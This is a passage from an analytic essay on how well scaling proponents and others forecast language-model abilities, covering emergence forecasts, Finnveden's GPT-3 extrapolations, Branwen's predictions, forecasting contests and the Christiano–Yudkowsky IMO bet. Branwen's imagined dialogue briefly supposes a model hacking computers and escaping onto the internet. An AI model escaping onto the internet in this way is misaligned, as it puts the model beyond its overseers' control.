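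Across five model families and three tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method was sometimes far off. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score of almost 100 percent on a competition mathematics test for a model that scored 12 percent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

This is the best result so far for tasks that small models can barely do, and it extrapolates a thousandfold, as OpenAI's HumanEval forecast did. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested their method on models that already existed, whereas OpenAI made its forecast in advance. They also needed several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Chance differences between runs are a problem for any such forecast, since Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size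 can master a task or fail it entirely depending on the random seed. Somebody also has to write the worked solutions, so the method can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### A consistent order of skills

Forecasters may be able to predict the order in which abilities appear even if they can't predict when each one will appear. In April 2026, Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 simple tasks and models from four open families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task during training, then compared the order across models.

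The orders were very similar. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words (such as capitalizing them), finding facts in a passage, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came after these, and arithmetic with several steps came late. The agreement held even between models trained on quite different mixtures of text and code.

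Some of the agreement may reflect shared failures, since Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. The agreement also dropped substantially when they defined success relative to each model's own best score rather than by a fixed accuracy. They argue that the fixed accuracy is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being any good at the task.

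They also expected models to learn a combined task, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it, no earlier than its parts. This was true in 54 of 76 cases. Models learned the combined task before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in 3.

Liu and colleagues could also reconstruct a combined task's learning curve quite accurately from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations in the model. This isn't yet a forecast of a new ability, because they built each task's representation from prompts that the model had answered correctly. The order in which models learn tasks is more useful for forecasting. Someone who sees a model master capitalization but not logic has good reason to expect it to learn logic before multi-step arithmetic, but no basis for predicting the date or model size at which it will learn either.

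### Emergence forecasts registered in advance

In 2026 work, Howe predicted when induction would appear by watching a circuit that forms earlier. Howe fixed the forecasting rule and the standard for passing in a public code repository before training the test models. This makes it harder to adjust the rule after seeing the results, although no outside body held the registration.

The first version of the rule predicted that induction would appear a fixed number of updates after the earlier circuit formed. Howe then found that halving the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, more than doubled this gap. Across 80 runs, however, the circuit consistently formed after about 84 percent of the updates needed for induction. A new rule therefore predicted induction at 1.11 to 1.36 times the circuit's formation time, or between updates 5,550 and 6,800 if the circuit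 formed at update 5,000. Howe registered this rule too, and it was right in all 5 runs at a learning rate that none of the earlier models had used.

These tiny models had only two layers and were trained on artificial languages. Howe also examined public models of up to 1 billion parameters and found that the circuit came before induction in all three families. But Howe couldn't test the timing rule on those models, because that requires many runs with the same settings. The method also gives a warning only during a training run, in the last sixth of the wait. A company deciding whether to train a larger model would need the forecast before the run began.

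### What was possible in 2019 and 2020

The part of the two-step method that predicts loss was available in time for GPT-3. Joel Hestness and colleagues published power laws for the loss of neural networks in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues did the same for language models in January 2020. Fitting a second curve to test scores would have required no new mathematics, but the earliest attempts to predict task performance from scale that Lourie and colleagues cite are from 2022.

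In 2019, forecasters had much less data. GPT-2 came in four sizes, and GPT-3 would have more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest. That gap is probably beyond the hundredfold limit found for GSM8K, and far beyond the range of forecasts based on finetuning, which was already a standard technique. By 2020, OpenAI also had the smaller GPT-3 models. Since all eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, those with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters used roughly 1/65, 1/26 and 1/13 of the full model's compute. If OpenAI had the smaller models before it trained the largest, it was in a far better position to forecast than anyone outside the company.

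Which abilities these methods could have reached depends on what the smaller models could already do:

| Ability | Evidence in smaller models | Could a forecaster have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and reading questions | GPT-2 answered some correctly | Yes for the direction, only roughly for the score |
| Three-digit addition | Some correct sums at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters | Yes from the GPT-3 family, no from GPT-2 |
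| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Chance at every size | No |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Small models did worse with written steps | No, a fitted curve would have pointed the wrong way |
| Programming | No HumanEval until 2021 | Only if someone had written a test and found a model that sometimes passed it |

Hints might have extended this list. A forecaster in 2020 could have tried hiding words in worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Marin's method wasn't possible then, because nobody had a more capable language model to take a score curve from. Howe's method wasn't possible either, because researchers had not yet identified the circuits behind induction.

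GSM8K and MMLU didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3 either, so a forecaster would have had to create the tests before predicting scores on them. Forecasting arithmetic didn't require an existing benchmark, because a short program can generate and grade any number of sums.

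## How did dated forecasts of specific abilities turn out?

Two of the best-known quantified forecasts came from company insiders. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's programming results, while Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of the code within six months was wrong as he worded it. From 2020 onward, people outside the leading companies also published forecasts about named tests, and most of the results are now known. Some of these forecasters were scaling proponents, while others had no stake in scaling and were just trying to be accurate.

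### Ten trillion parameters

Branwen made one of the earliest dated forecasts in May 2020, judging by eye from GPT-3's graphs. *The Scaling Hypothesis* predicted that "many benchmarks like the Winograd schema WinoGrande would fall by 10t parameters." Ten trillion parameters is 57 times the size of GPT-3. A typical WinoGrande question describes two boys who woke up at different times and asks which of them had less time to get ready for school. GPT-3 scored 77.7 percent with examples in its prompt, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 94 percent for people.

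Branwen named a benchmark and a scale but didn't define "fall", so whether the forecast came true depends on how the model is tested. In 2022, Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google trained a 269-billion-parameter model on WinoGrande's practice questions, and it scored about 96 percent. If that counts, the benchmark fell within two years, to a model 37 times smaller than Branwen had allowed for. But the GPT-3 graphs show models that had only seen examples in a prompt. Tested that way in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent, still below human performance. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't say how close it was to ten trillion parameters.

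### Extending GPT-3's curves

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used fitted curves to make the kind of forecast Branwen had made by eye. It is the closest thing to a quantified forecast across many tasks by a scaling proponent. It is also an early version of the two-step method, which predicts a model's loss and then its scores, and was published two years before the earliest attempts that Lourie and colleagues cite.

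Finnveden started with the few-shot scores of all eight GPT-3 models and sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. To compare them, he put every score on the same scale:

normalized score = (score − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)

Where he knew the human score, he set the maximum about 5 points above it. For WinoGrande that would be 99 percent, so GPT-3's 77.7 percent becomes (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.57.

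Finnveden then plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. He didn't plot them against size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a curve of score against size would have understated the gains from scaling up efficiently. He fitted straight lines and S-curves, and used the scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss. He trusted the S-curves more, though he thought their predictions were more likely to be too low than too high.

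Most categories improved at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling stayed flat and then rose steeply. People had written the ANLI questions to make language models answer wrongly, and only the largest GPT-3 had begun to improve on them. Finnveden drew no straight lines for these three and no S-curve for ANLI. He suspected that arithmetic and unscrambling scores rise quickly because these are narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick.

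He also noticed that OpenAI's graph of average performance exaggerated the speedup at the end. The average gave every benchmark equal weight, and ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic, while a typical category had about 4.5. When he weighted the categories equally, much of the speedup disappeared.

Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would require at least a thousandfold increase in compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough, but thought a 10,000-fold increase might be. If developers kept scaling the same design, he thought they would more likely than not reach near-perfect scores after a 100,000-fold to millionfold increase. He expected a model with such scores to be easy to adapt for customer service, scheduling and routine programming. None of his benchmarks tested programming,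 but GPT-3 was already doing it well, so he assumed it would improve along with the benchmark scores.

### PaLM and GPT-4 against the curves

In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens of text. Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) added its scores to his graph without refitting the curves. PaLM was right on trend for commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. It was above trend on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, and below trend on completing passages, answering factual questions, and working out what a pronoun refers to (the category that includes WinoGrande). Its average score was on trend.

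Finnveden didn't rely much on the average, because his weighting of the benchmarks was arbitrary and he had guessed some of the maximum scores. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and training data. He also pointed out that training methods should have improved in the two years since GPT-3. A model that only matched the old trend despite better methods had, if anything, gained slightly less from scale than he predicted.

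In May 2023 he made a similar comparison for GPT-4, although OpenAI had reported results on only four of his 20-plus benchmarks. GPT-4's average was again on trend. It did better than expected on the school science questions in ARC Challenge, as expected on HellaSwag, and worse than expected on WinoGrande and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic.

The GPT-4 comparison was a weaker test of the 2020 forecast than the PaLM comparison, because by then Finnveden had refitted the curves to include PaLM and switched to a newer scaling law that predicts faster progress for the same compute. He also had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 64 times GPT-3's. His original remark that a hundredfold increase probably wouldn't be enough can be checked more directly, and it was right for the four benchmarks as a group. GPT-4 got about 95 percent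 on HellaSwag, close to human performance, but still had clear room to improve on WinoGrande and DROP.

Finnveden predicted averages well and categories moderately well. But GPT-3 could already partly do the tests he used, and by 2022 he thought that harder ones such as MMLU would be more informative. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) examined MMLU and BIG-bench, using 36 model sizes across a 100,000-fold range of compute, and found that overall scores on these also followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

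### Branwen's forecasts for 2023 and 2024

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Branwen listed predictions for the next two years and later graded some of them in bracketed notes. Nearly all of the predictions specify an ability and a deadline but no target score, so the grades are partly subjective.

Branwen wrote that video generation was the "next modality that will fall", because earlier systems had shown it to be expensive rather than intrinsically hard. Branwen also warned that the engineering could take a long time. In February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, which turns written descriptions into short videos, and released it to subscribers that December. Branwen hasn't graded this forecast, but it appears to have come true.

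Branwen also expected parameter counts to stop growing. DeepMind had just published a new scaling law along with its Chinchilla model. In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens:

reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

For PaLM, the first term is 0.042 nats and the second is 0.192, so most of the remaining loss was due to a shortage of text. Doubling the parameters takes as much compute as doubling the text, but it would lower PaLM's loss by only about 0.009 nats, compared with 0.034 for doubling the text. Branwen concluded that PaLM would be the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) and that companies would train models of about that size on more data.

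PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, fits this forecast. It had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text, according to a leak reported by CNBC. No one can fully check the forecast from public information because OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the sizes of their main models. The forecast is also about how companies would build models, not what the models would be able to do. If it was right, though, it undermines Branwen's 2020 forecast, because scaling to ten trillion parameters was no longer the obvious way to get a better score on WinoGrande.

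Branwen's biggest miss was forecasting that tech giants would keep their models from the public for fear of bad publicity, so that new abilities might go unnoticed. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its success pushed competitors to release their own chatbots. Branwen later wrote that this kind of shock is impossible to predict, since nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realized how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient website would be.

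Some other misses came from expecting too much of scale. Branwen predicted that the largest vision models would solve adversarial robustness, the problem of correctly classifying images that someone has subtly altered to cause mistakes. In a 2025 note, Branwen called this "not yet proven" and added that researchers had largely abandoned the approach. Branwen also expected models to keep learning after release without forgetting what they knew. By Branwen's account, research still supports this, but nobody uses it in practice. Branwen graded another forecast largely true, that neural networks would take over the analysis of spreadsheet-like data, but noted that specialists in older methods still deny it.

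Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer who expected rapid progress, described each year from 2022 to 2026 in a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021). He imagined that by 2024 developers would have models write notes to themselves in a "stream of consciousness", which is close to chain-of-thought reasoning. He expected the models to get distracted and produce gibberish, even after further training, but in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons in this way. His forecast that systems built from several cooperating models would do impressive things in 2024, but be unreliable at most tasks, was more accurate. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found over half of the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct, and concluded that the scenario was too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do.

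### The forecasting contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. Computer science undergraduates had scored between 40 and 90 percent on it, while the best model in 2021 scored 6.9 percent.

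These were the first year's results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes (classifying images) | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The forecasters had given 90 percent confidence ranges as well as single numbers, and the results for MATH and MMLU were both above those ranges. They had not expected models to reach 52 percent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. By January 1, 2025, the best score was 94.8 percent, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site. The forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, adversarial robustness, and Branwen overestimated it too.

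The contest had weaknesses, since the prizes came to about $20 per question for each participant and Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 even for 2026. The date also mattered, because Google released the record result on June 30, the day the question closed.

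The forecasters had reason to be cautious about MATH. The paper that introduced the benchmark had reported that "accuracy is increasing very slowly with model size" and that scale alone wouldn't be enough for substantial progress. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI, cites this as evidence that the field underestimated language models, but the warning was partly right. The record came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, attempted each problem many times, and gave the most common answer. Extrapolating MATH scores from model size alone would have missed the jump, just as extrapolating GSM8K scores that way would have missed PaLM's gains from chain-of-thought prompting.

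### A second year of forecasts

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 with his reasoning, and reviewed both in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4 percent, somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters gave a reasonable range for MATH but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. When their MMLU median was 72.5 percent, Steinhardt publicly called it too low because combining two existing methods should already give 74.2 percent.

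Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons, he could check whether he had been right about the causes. He estimated that the MATH record had risen by 18 points, and broke the gain down like this:

| Source of improvement | Points |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and data | +4 |
| A larger model | +5 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
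| Less specialized mathematical text | −1 |

By this rough accounting, scale contributed at most 11 points. Steinhardt had anticipated most of these sources but forgot that new models would train on more data. He also expected improved prompts to produce better reasoning, but it probably came mainly from further training. He correctly predicted that general scaling would bring most of the gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scaling was therefore a better guide to progress on MMLU than on MATH, where the technique mattered almost as much.

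Forecasts improved after one surprise, which suggests that the forecasters of 2021 lacked experience with this kind of question more than they lacked skill. Steinhardt's later success is less impressive because he made his forecasts in July 2022, after Google had published the Minerva result.

### The tournament of 2022

That year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict risks to humanity and shorter-term developments in technology. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. They discussed their disagreements and could revise their forecasts.

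The institute scored the first questions in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability, in percent, that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
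| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. Steinhardt had seen signs of this in 2023. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would pass 55 percent in 2024, apparently because many didn't foresee or hadn't yet heard of Minerva. Experts and superforecasters later raised their forecasts sharply, but the experts' median for 2024 reached only 80 percent, about 15 points below the score models had reached by the start of 2025.

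The participants expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. For example, they predicted that machines would remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Across all 38 resolved questions, though, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Its success therefore doesn't mean that extending trends would have predicted the MATH scores.

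Surveys of machine learning researchers show a similar error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, asked them in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 forecasts were reasonably good overall, but progress was slower than expected in game-playing and robotics and faster in language and programming. In mid-2022, respondents thought it would take years for AI to write a high school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

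Branwen, Finnveden and Kokotajlo did not forecast 2022 scores on MATH or MMLU, so nobody can compare them with the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest on the same questions. Branwen and Finnveden were more accurate about the overall direction of language models, but they chose their own questions, while Steinhardt's forecasters answered questions set by someone else, including one on a test that language models had barely begun to pass.

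### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have since become less consistently pessimistic. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year's AI progress in a survey described in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. Respondents underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (forecast 60 percent, best score 72.6), and on the hacking test Cybench (forecast 62 percent, best score 82). They slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software.

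The FrontierMath result is less remarkable than it looks. The best score was 2 percent when the survey opened, but OpenAI announced a model that scored 24 percent while the survey was still open. People who responded after that only had to predict the remaining 16 points.

AI progress on longer tasks and original research has continued to exceed some forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten predictions from that January. By early March, her estimate of the longest software task AI could complete half the time was already clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

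## What would show that proponents knew something others did not?

An accurate forecast earns little credit if everyone else expected the same thing. Scaling proponents had better information only if they knew something that let them assign a higher probability than others did to what happened. Their best record is in predicting loss, and a well-known argument in 2021 was about whether predicting loss counts as foresight.

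### The 2021 dispute about straight lines

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in an online chat whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected gradual progress. Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the most important changes might come with little warning. They published the chat that November, and some commenters discussed GPT-3.

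Matthew Barnett plotted language models' results on Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text. GPT-3 was only about one or two years ahead of the trend, so Barnett didn't find it very shocking. Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank." Nobody could have known from the chart that a model would be a toy at 0.95 bits per character, largely useless at 0.90 and useful at 0.80.

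Branwen then wrote an imaginary dialogue with a forecaster who has drawn a straight line through the loss. The forecaster can't say at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas, how large a model must be for few-shot learning, which ability will follow programming, or how much money another drop of 0.01 bits will bring in. The forecaster answers "Lines go straight?" when the questioner finally asks what the analysis does reveal about safety or the economy.

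Branwen still believed in scaling, and thought GPT-3 mattered because it continued a trend that many people had expected to stop. But Branwen saw a trend as a stack of S-curves, in which each method eventually stops improving and the trend continues only if someone finds the next one. Go programs that relied only on an older search method stalled and never approached the level of human champions. Anyone who had extrapolated from their progress to superhuman play would have been right only because DeepMind built AlphaGo.

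Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen and compared the gradualists' argument to a shell game. He said that abilities jump around, but gradualists point to a smooth line underneath and expect everyone to conclude that the abilities will be smooth too. He allowed that the lines could predict abilities for someone who had watched the same history on a few other planets and knew where on the line each ability appeared.

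Christiano answered that people who work on these models usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, so Branwen's forecaster was a straw man. He offered to forecast benchmarks and revenue, and invited Yudkowsky to propose something better if those missed the point. Barnett challenged Yudkowsky to name a jump, make it measurable and bet on it. Barnett would have been surprised if many important measures had jumped while the loss fell smoothly. He cited a Google chatbot whose ratings for sensible and specific replies rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell.

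### How the arguments hold up

Branwen was right that forecasters could not answer any of the questions in the dialogue from the loss alone, but they already had more than the loss. In May 2020, Branwen had answered the question about Winograd schemas by predicting that models would solve them by the time they reached ten trillion parameters, and Finnveden had published curves for a set of tasks that December. They could do this because GPT-3 could already partly do those tasks. Forecasters could not have used either method to predict when a model would hack its way onto the internet.

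Barnett was less accurate in expecting task scores to improve smoothly, since Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on fewer than half of their tasks. But many of the other tasks changed irregularly rather than in jumps.

Barnett argued that the failure to predict GPT-3's abilities counts against a theory only if its supporters were making predictions about them. This is correct, but supporters who made no such predictions can't claim credit for them either. Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted in 2018 what a model of GPT-2's size would do, and that few-shot learning would follow at about ten times that size. Barnett knew of no one, and replied that this was a far more specific question than whether the measured trend would continue.

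The call for bets was fair, but Yudkowsky reasonably objected that some milestones are hard to define even in hindsight, such as GPT-3 becoming useful with only a good prompt. A forecaster in 2019 could have made this measurable by predicting that an untuned model would match a finetuned one on five of ten named tasks, but only if they already suspected that prompting would matter.

### Transistors and the iPhone

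Another commenter defended the straight line by comparing it to Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more and cheaper transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted from the chart at what transistor density the iPhone would appear, or when microcontrollers would become cheap enough to replace simple switches, but anyone who trusted it knew that computing had more surprises to come. Likewise, the commenter argued, someone who had never seen GPT-3's writing could tell from its perplexity alone that its abilities must be impressive. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point using economic growth.

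The comparison is a good defense of general capability forecasts, but it makes the loss look more useful than it is. Engineers can often work out how much computation a program needs. If a job costs $1,000 to run and the price of computing halves every two years, the job will cost about $1 after 20 years. Someone who knows what the job is worth can estimate when it will become affordable. Nobody could have made the same calculation for programming in 2019, because nobody knew what loss a model needed to be able to program.

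The commenter partly answered this. Loss measures how well a model imitates human text, which makes it a continuous version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A lower loss is therefore meaningful. But the argument is strongest for a model that predicts text as well as people do, and it is little help in understanding models that have not reached that level.

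Forecasters can even predict a jump from a straight-line trend if they know where the threshold is. A third commenter gave the example of Go ratings. Under the Elo system, which Go and chess both use, a program rated 400 points below a professional wins about 9 percent of its games against them. It wins half at the same rating and 91 percent at 400 points above. If its rating rises by 200 points a year, it covers that whole range in four years. Forecasters can predict this because they know the professional's rating. To do the same for language models, they needed measurements of the equivalent thresholds, which few people had tried to make by 2021.

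### A weak and a strong hypothesis

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split the proponents' view into two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law in training compute. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis easy to test, since a flattening curve would refute it. But they call it uninteresting on its own, because people care about the loss only if it is connected to ability. Even the weak hypothesis needs exact numbers. They put the exponent between −0.1 and −0.35, whereas the formula fitted to the GPT-3 family has an exponent of −0.048. Taken literally, their version was already false for language models, although nobody would give up on scaling for that reason.

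Critics of the strong hypothesis argue that it can't be tested in its present form. If abilities are unpredictable by definition, a model's lack of an ability doesn't count against the hypothesis, and a proponent can always expect the next ability from a larger model. They want researchers to register, before scaling up, which abilities they expect to appear, and to use several kinds of metric.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the strong hypothesis as they define it, but a proponent could easily fix it by predicting how many abilities will emerge without predicting which ones. For example, a proponent could predict that a model trained with 100 times the compute will score above 50 percent on at least ten of 50 tasks on which today's model does no better than chance. This prediction is compatible with individual abilities being unpredictable, and it could turn out to be false. A large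 collection of tasks like BIG-bench would be enough to test it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question whether the tests measure what people think they do. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is a reason to believe that the tests measure something general. They see no such reason for language models, so they consider a chatbot's IQ score practically meaningless. This is a serious problem for forecasts that models will become intelligent or understand other minds, but it matters much less for forecasts that models will write working programs, because anyone can run the programs to see whether they work.

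### The conditions for an edge

Christiano told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants to be proved right by events has to "say something in advance about what you expect to happen." That is the first of five conditions a forecast has to meet before it can show an informational edge:

1. It has a date before the result, which rules out later recollections.
2. It can fail. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. A view that allows for both gains nothing from either.
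3. It includes a probability. "Models may learn to program" could mean 5 percent or 95.
4. The probability is higher than the one informed outsiders gave to the same event.
5. The forecaster's misses are on the record along with the hits.

Bayes' rule measures how strongly a forecast that meets these conditions favors one forecaster over another. If two people forecast the same event and it happens, the strength of the evidence for the first person is their probability divided by the second person's. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio uses the probabilities they gave to its not happening.

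Here are some invented numbers for a proponent and an informed outsider in 2019:

| Forecast | Proponent | Outsider | Factor if it happens | Factor if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss keeps falling along the trend | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| A named ability appears by 2021 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 |
| A belief nobody wrote down | unknown | unknown | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the proponent is the better guide to AI. If the loss keeps falling, the odds become 1.8 to 4, or 31 percent. Starting again from 20 percent, if the named ability appears, the odds become 10 to 4, or 71 percent. The second forecast is much stronger evidence for the proponent when it comes true, even though the proponent thought it would probably turn out wrong. The unrecorded belief leaves the reader at 20 percent, because the reader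 can't tell whether the proponent would have given a probability of 0.3 or 0.03.

The outsider's probability matters as much as the proponent's. If the outsider had also given the ability a probability of 0.3, the factor would be 1 and the forecast would show no edge, however impressive it looked later. A convenient choice of outsider can also exaggerate the edge. If the proponent and nine outsiders say 0.3 and a tenth outsider says 0.03, the factor is 10 against the tenth but only 1.1 against the outsiders' average. Brown and colleagues quoted researchers who doubted that more hardware and data were the way forward. Those quotations show that some researchers had doubts in 2020, but not what a typical expert thought about few-shot learning.

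Misses matter because a bold forecaster can collect hits by guessing often. Suppose the proponent names ten abilities and gives each a probability of 0.3, while the outsider gives each 0.03. If one appears, the combined factor is about 0.5, so the outsider comes out ahead. With two hits it is about 7, and with three it is about 100. (This assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, which abilities of the same model are not.)

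The same problem arises when many people make predictions. If 20 people each name a different ability that has a 3 percent chance of appearing, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of them will be right. Anyone who is right will seem to have known something others did not, unless readers also count the failed predictions.

Skeptics can get undeserved credit too. Yudkowsky complained about people who say every year that some achievement is more than five years away. They are right until five years before it happens, so they can have a long record of correct forecasts without being able to predict when it will happen.

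### A bet with numbers on both sides

The 2021 discussion produced one forecast that meets most of these conditions. Yudkowsky suspected that AI might soon improve dramatically at proving theorems, and the two men chose a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as the milestone. In this contest, high school students attempt six very hard problems.

Christiano at first gave an AI less than a 4 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus was at about 8 percent. Christiano raised his estimate to 8 percent after looking through past contests and realizing how often four correct answers had been enough for gold. He also calculated in advance how strongly each outcome would favor one forecaster over the other. A gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by a factor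 of 2 (16/8), and no gold medal would favor Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92/84).

Yudkowsky won. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. It concludes that the medals reveal little about progress, because the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck and separately gave a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests. Yudkowsky gave no number for that, so the forecast can't be used to compare them.

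The result also depends on whom Yudkowsky is compared with. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the 2025 gold medal a 2.3 percent chance, about a seventh of his 16 percent. But one commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16 percent. If that guess is right, Yudkowsky's forecast was better than the superforecasters' but no better than what most people in the field would have said.

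The bet also doesn't test what scaling proponents knew. Christiano planned to extrapolate theorem-proving scores along roughly straight lines, while allowing for a large increase in spending. Yudkowsky thought the field might be held back by a missing technique as well as a lack of money. Christiano, who was extrapolating trends, gave the lower probability to what happened, but he had also said that the field was too young for reliable trends.

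### A contrary forecast from someone who knew the models

A fair comparison needs outsiders who understood the technology, and one of the best informed was the blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as nost. By 2021 nost had run a chatbot on a series of ever larger language models and read tens of thousands of samples from them. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nost set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

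1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that understood every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The loss falls fast enough for models to become noticeably smarter at scales people can afford.

nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. If another tenfold increase in compute makes a model much smarter, then the scaling laws matter a great deal. If it takes a hundred such increases, they don't.

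nost expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal." They would automate routine language work, but they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, or really in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but reasoning would remain a weak point and little would come of it. GPT-3 had written a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital. nost predicted that GPT-4 would make this sort of mistake a little less often but would still make it.

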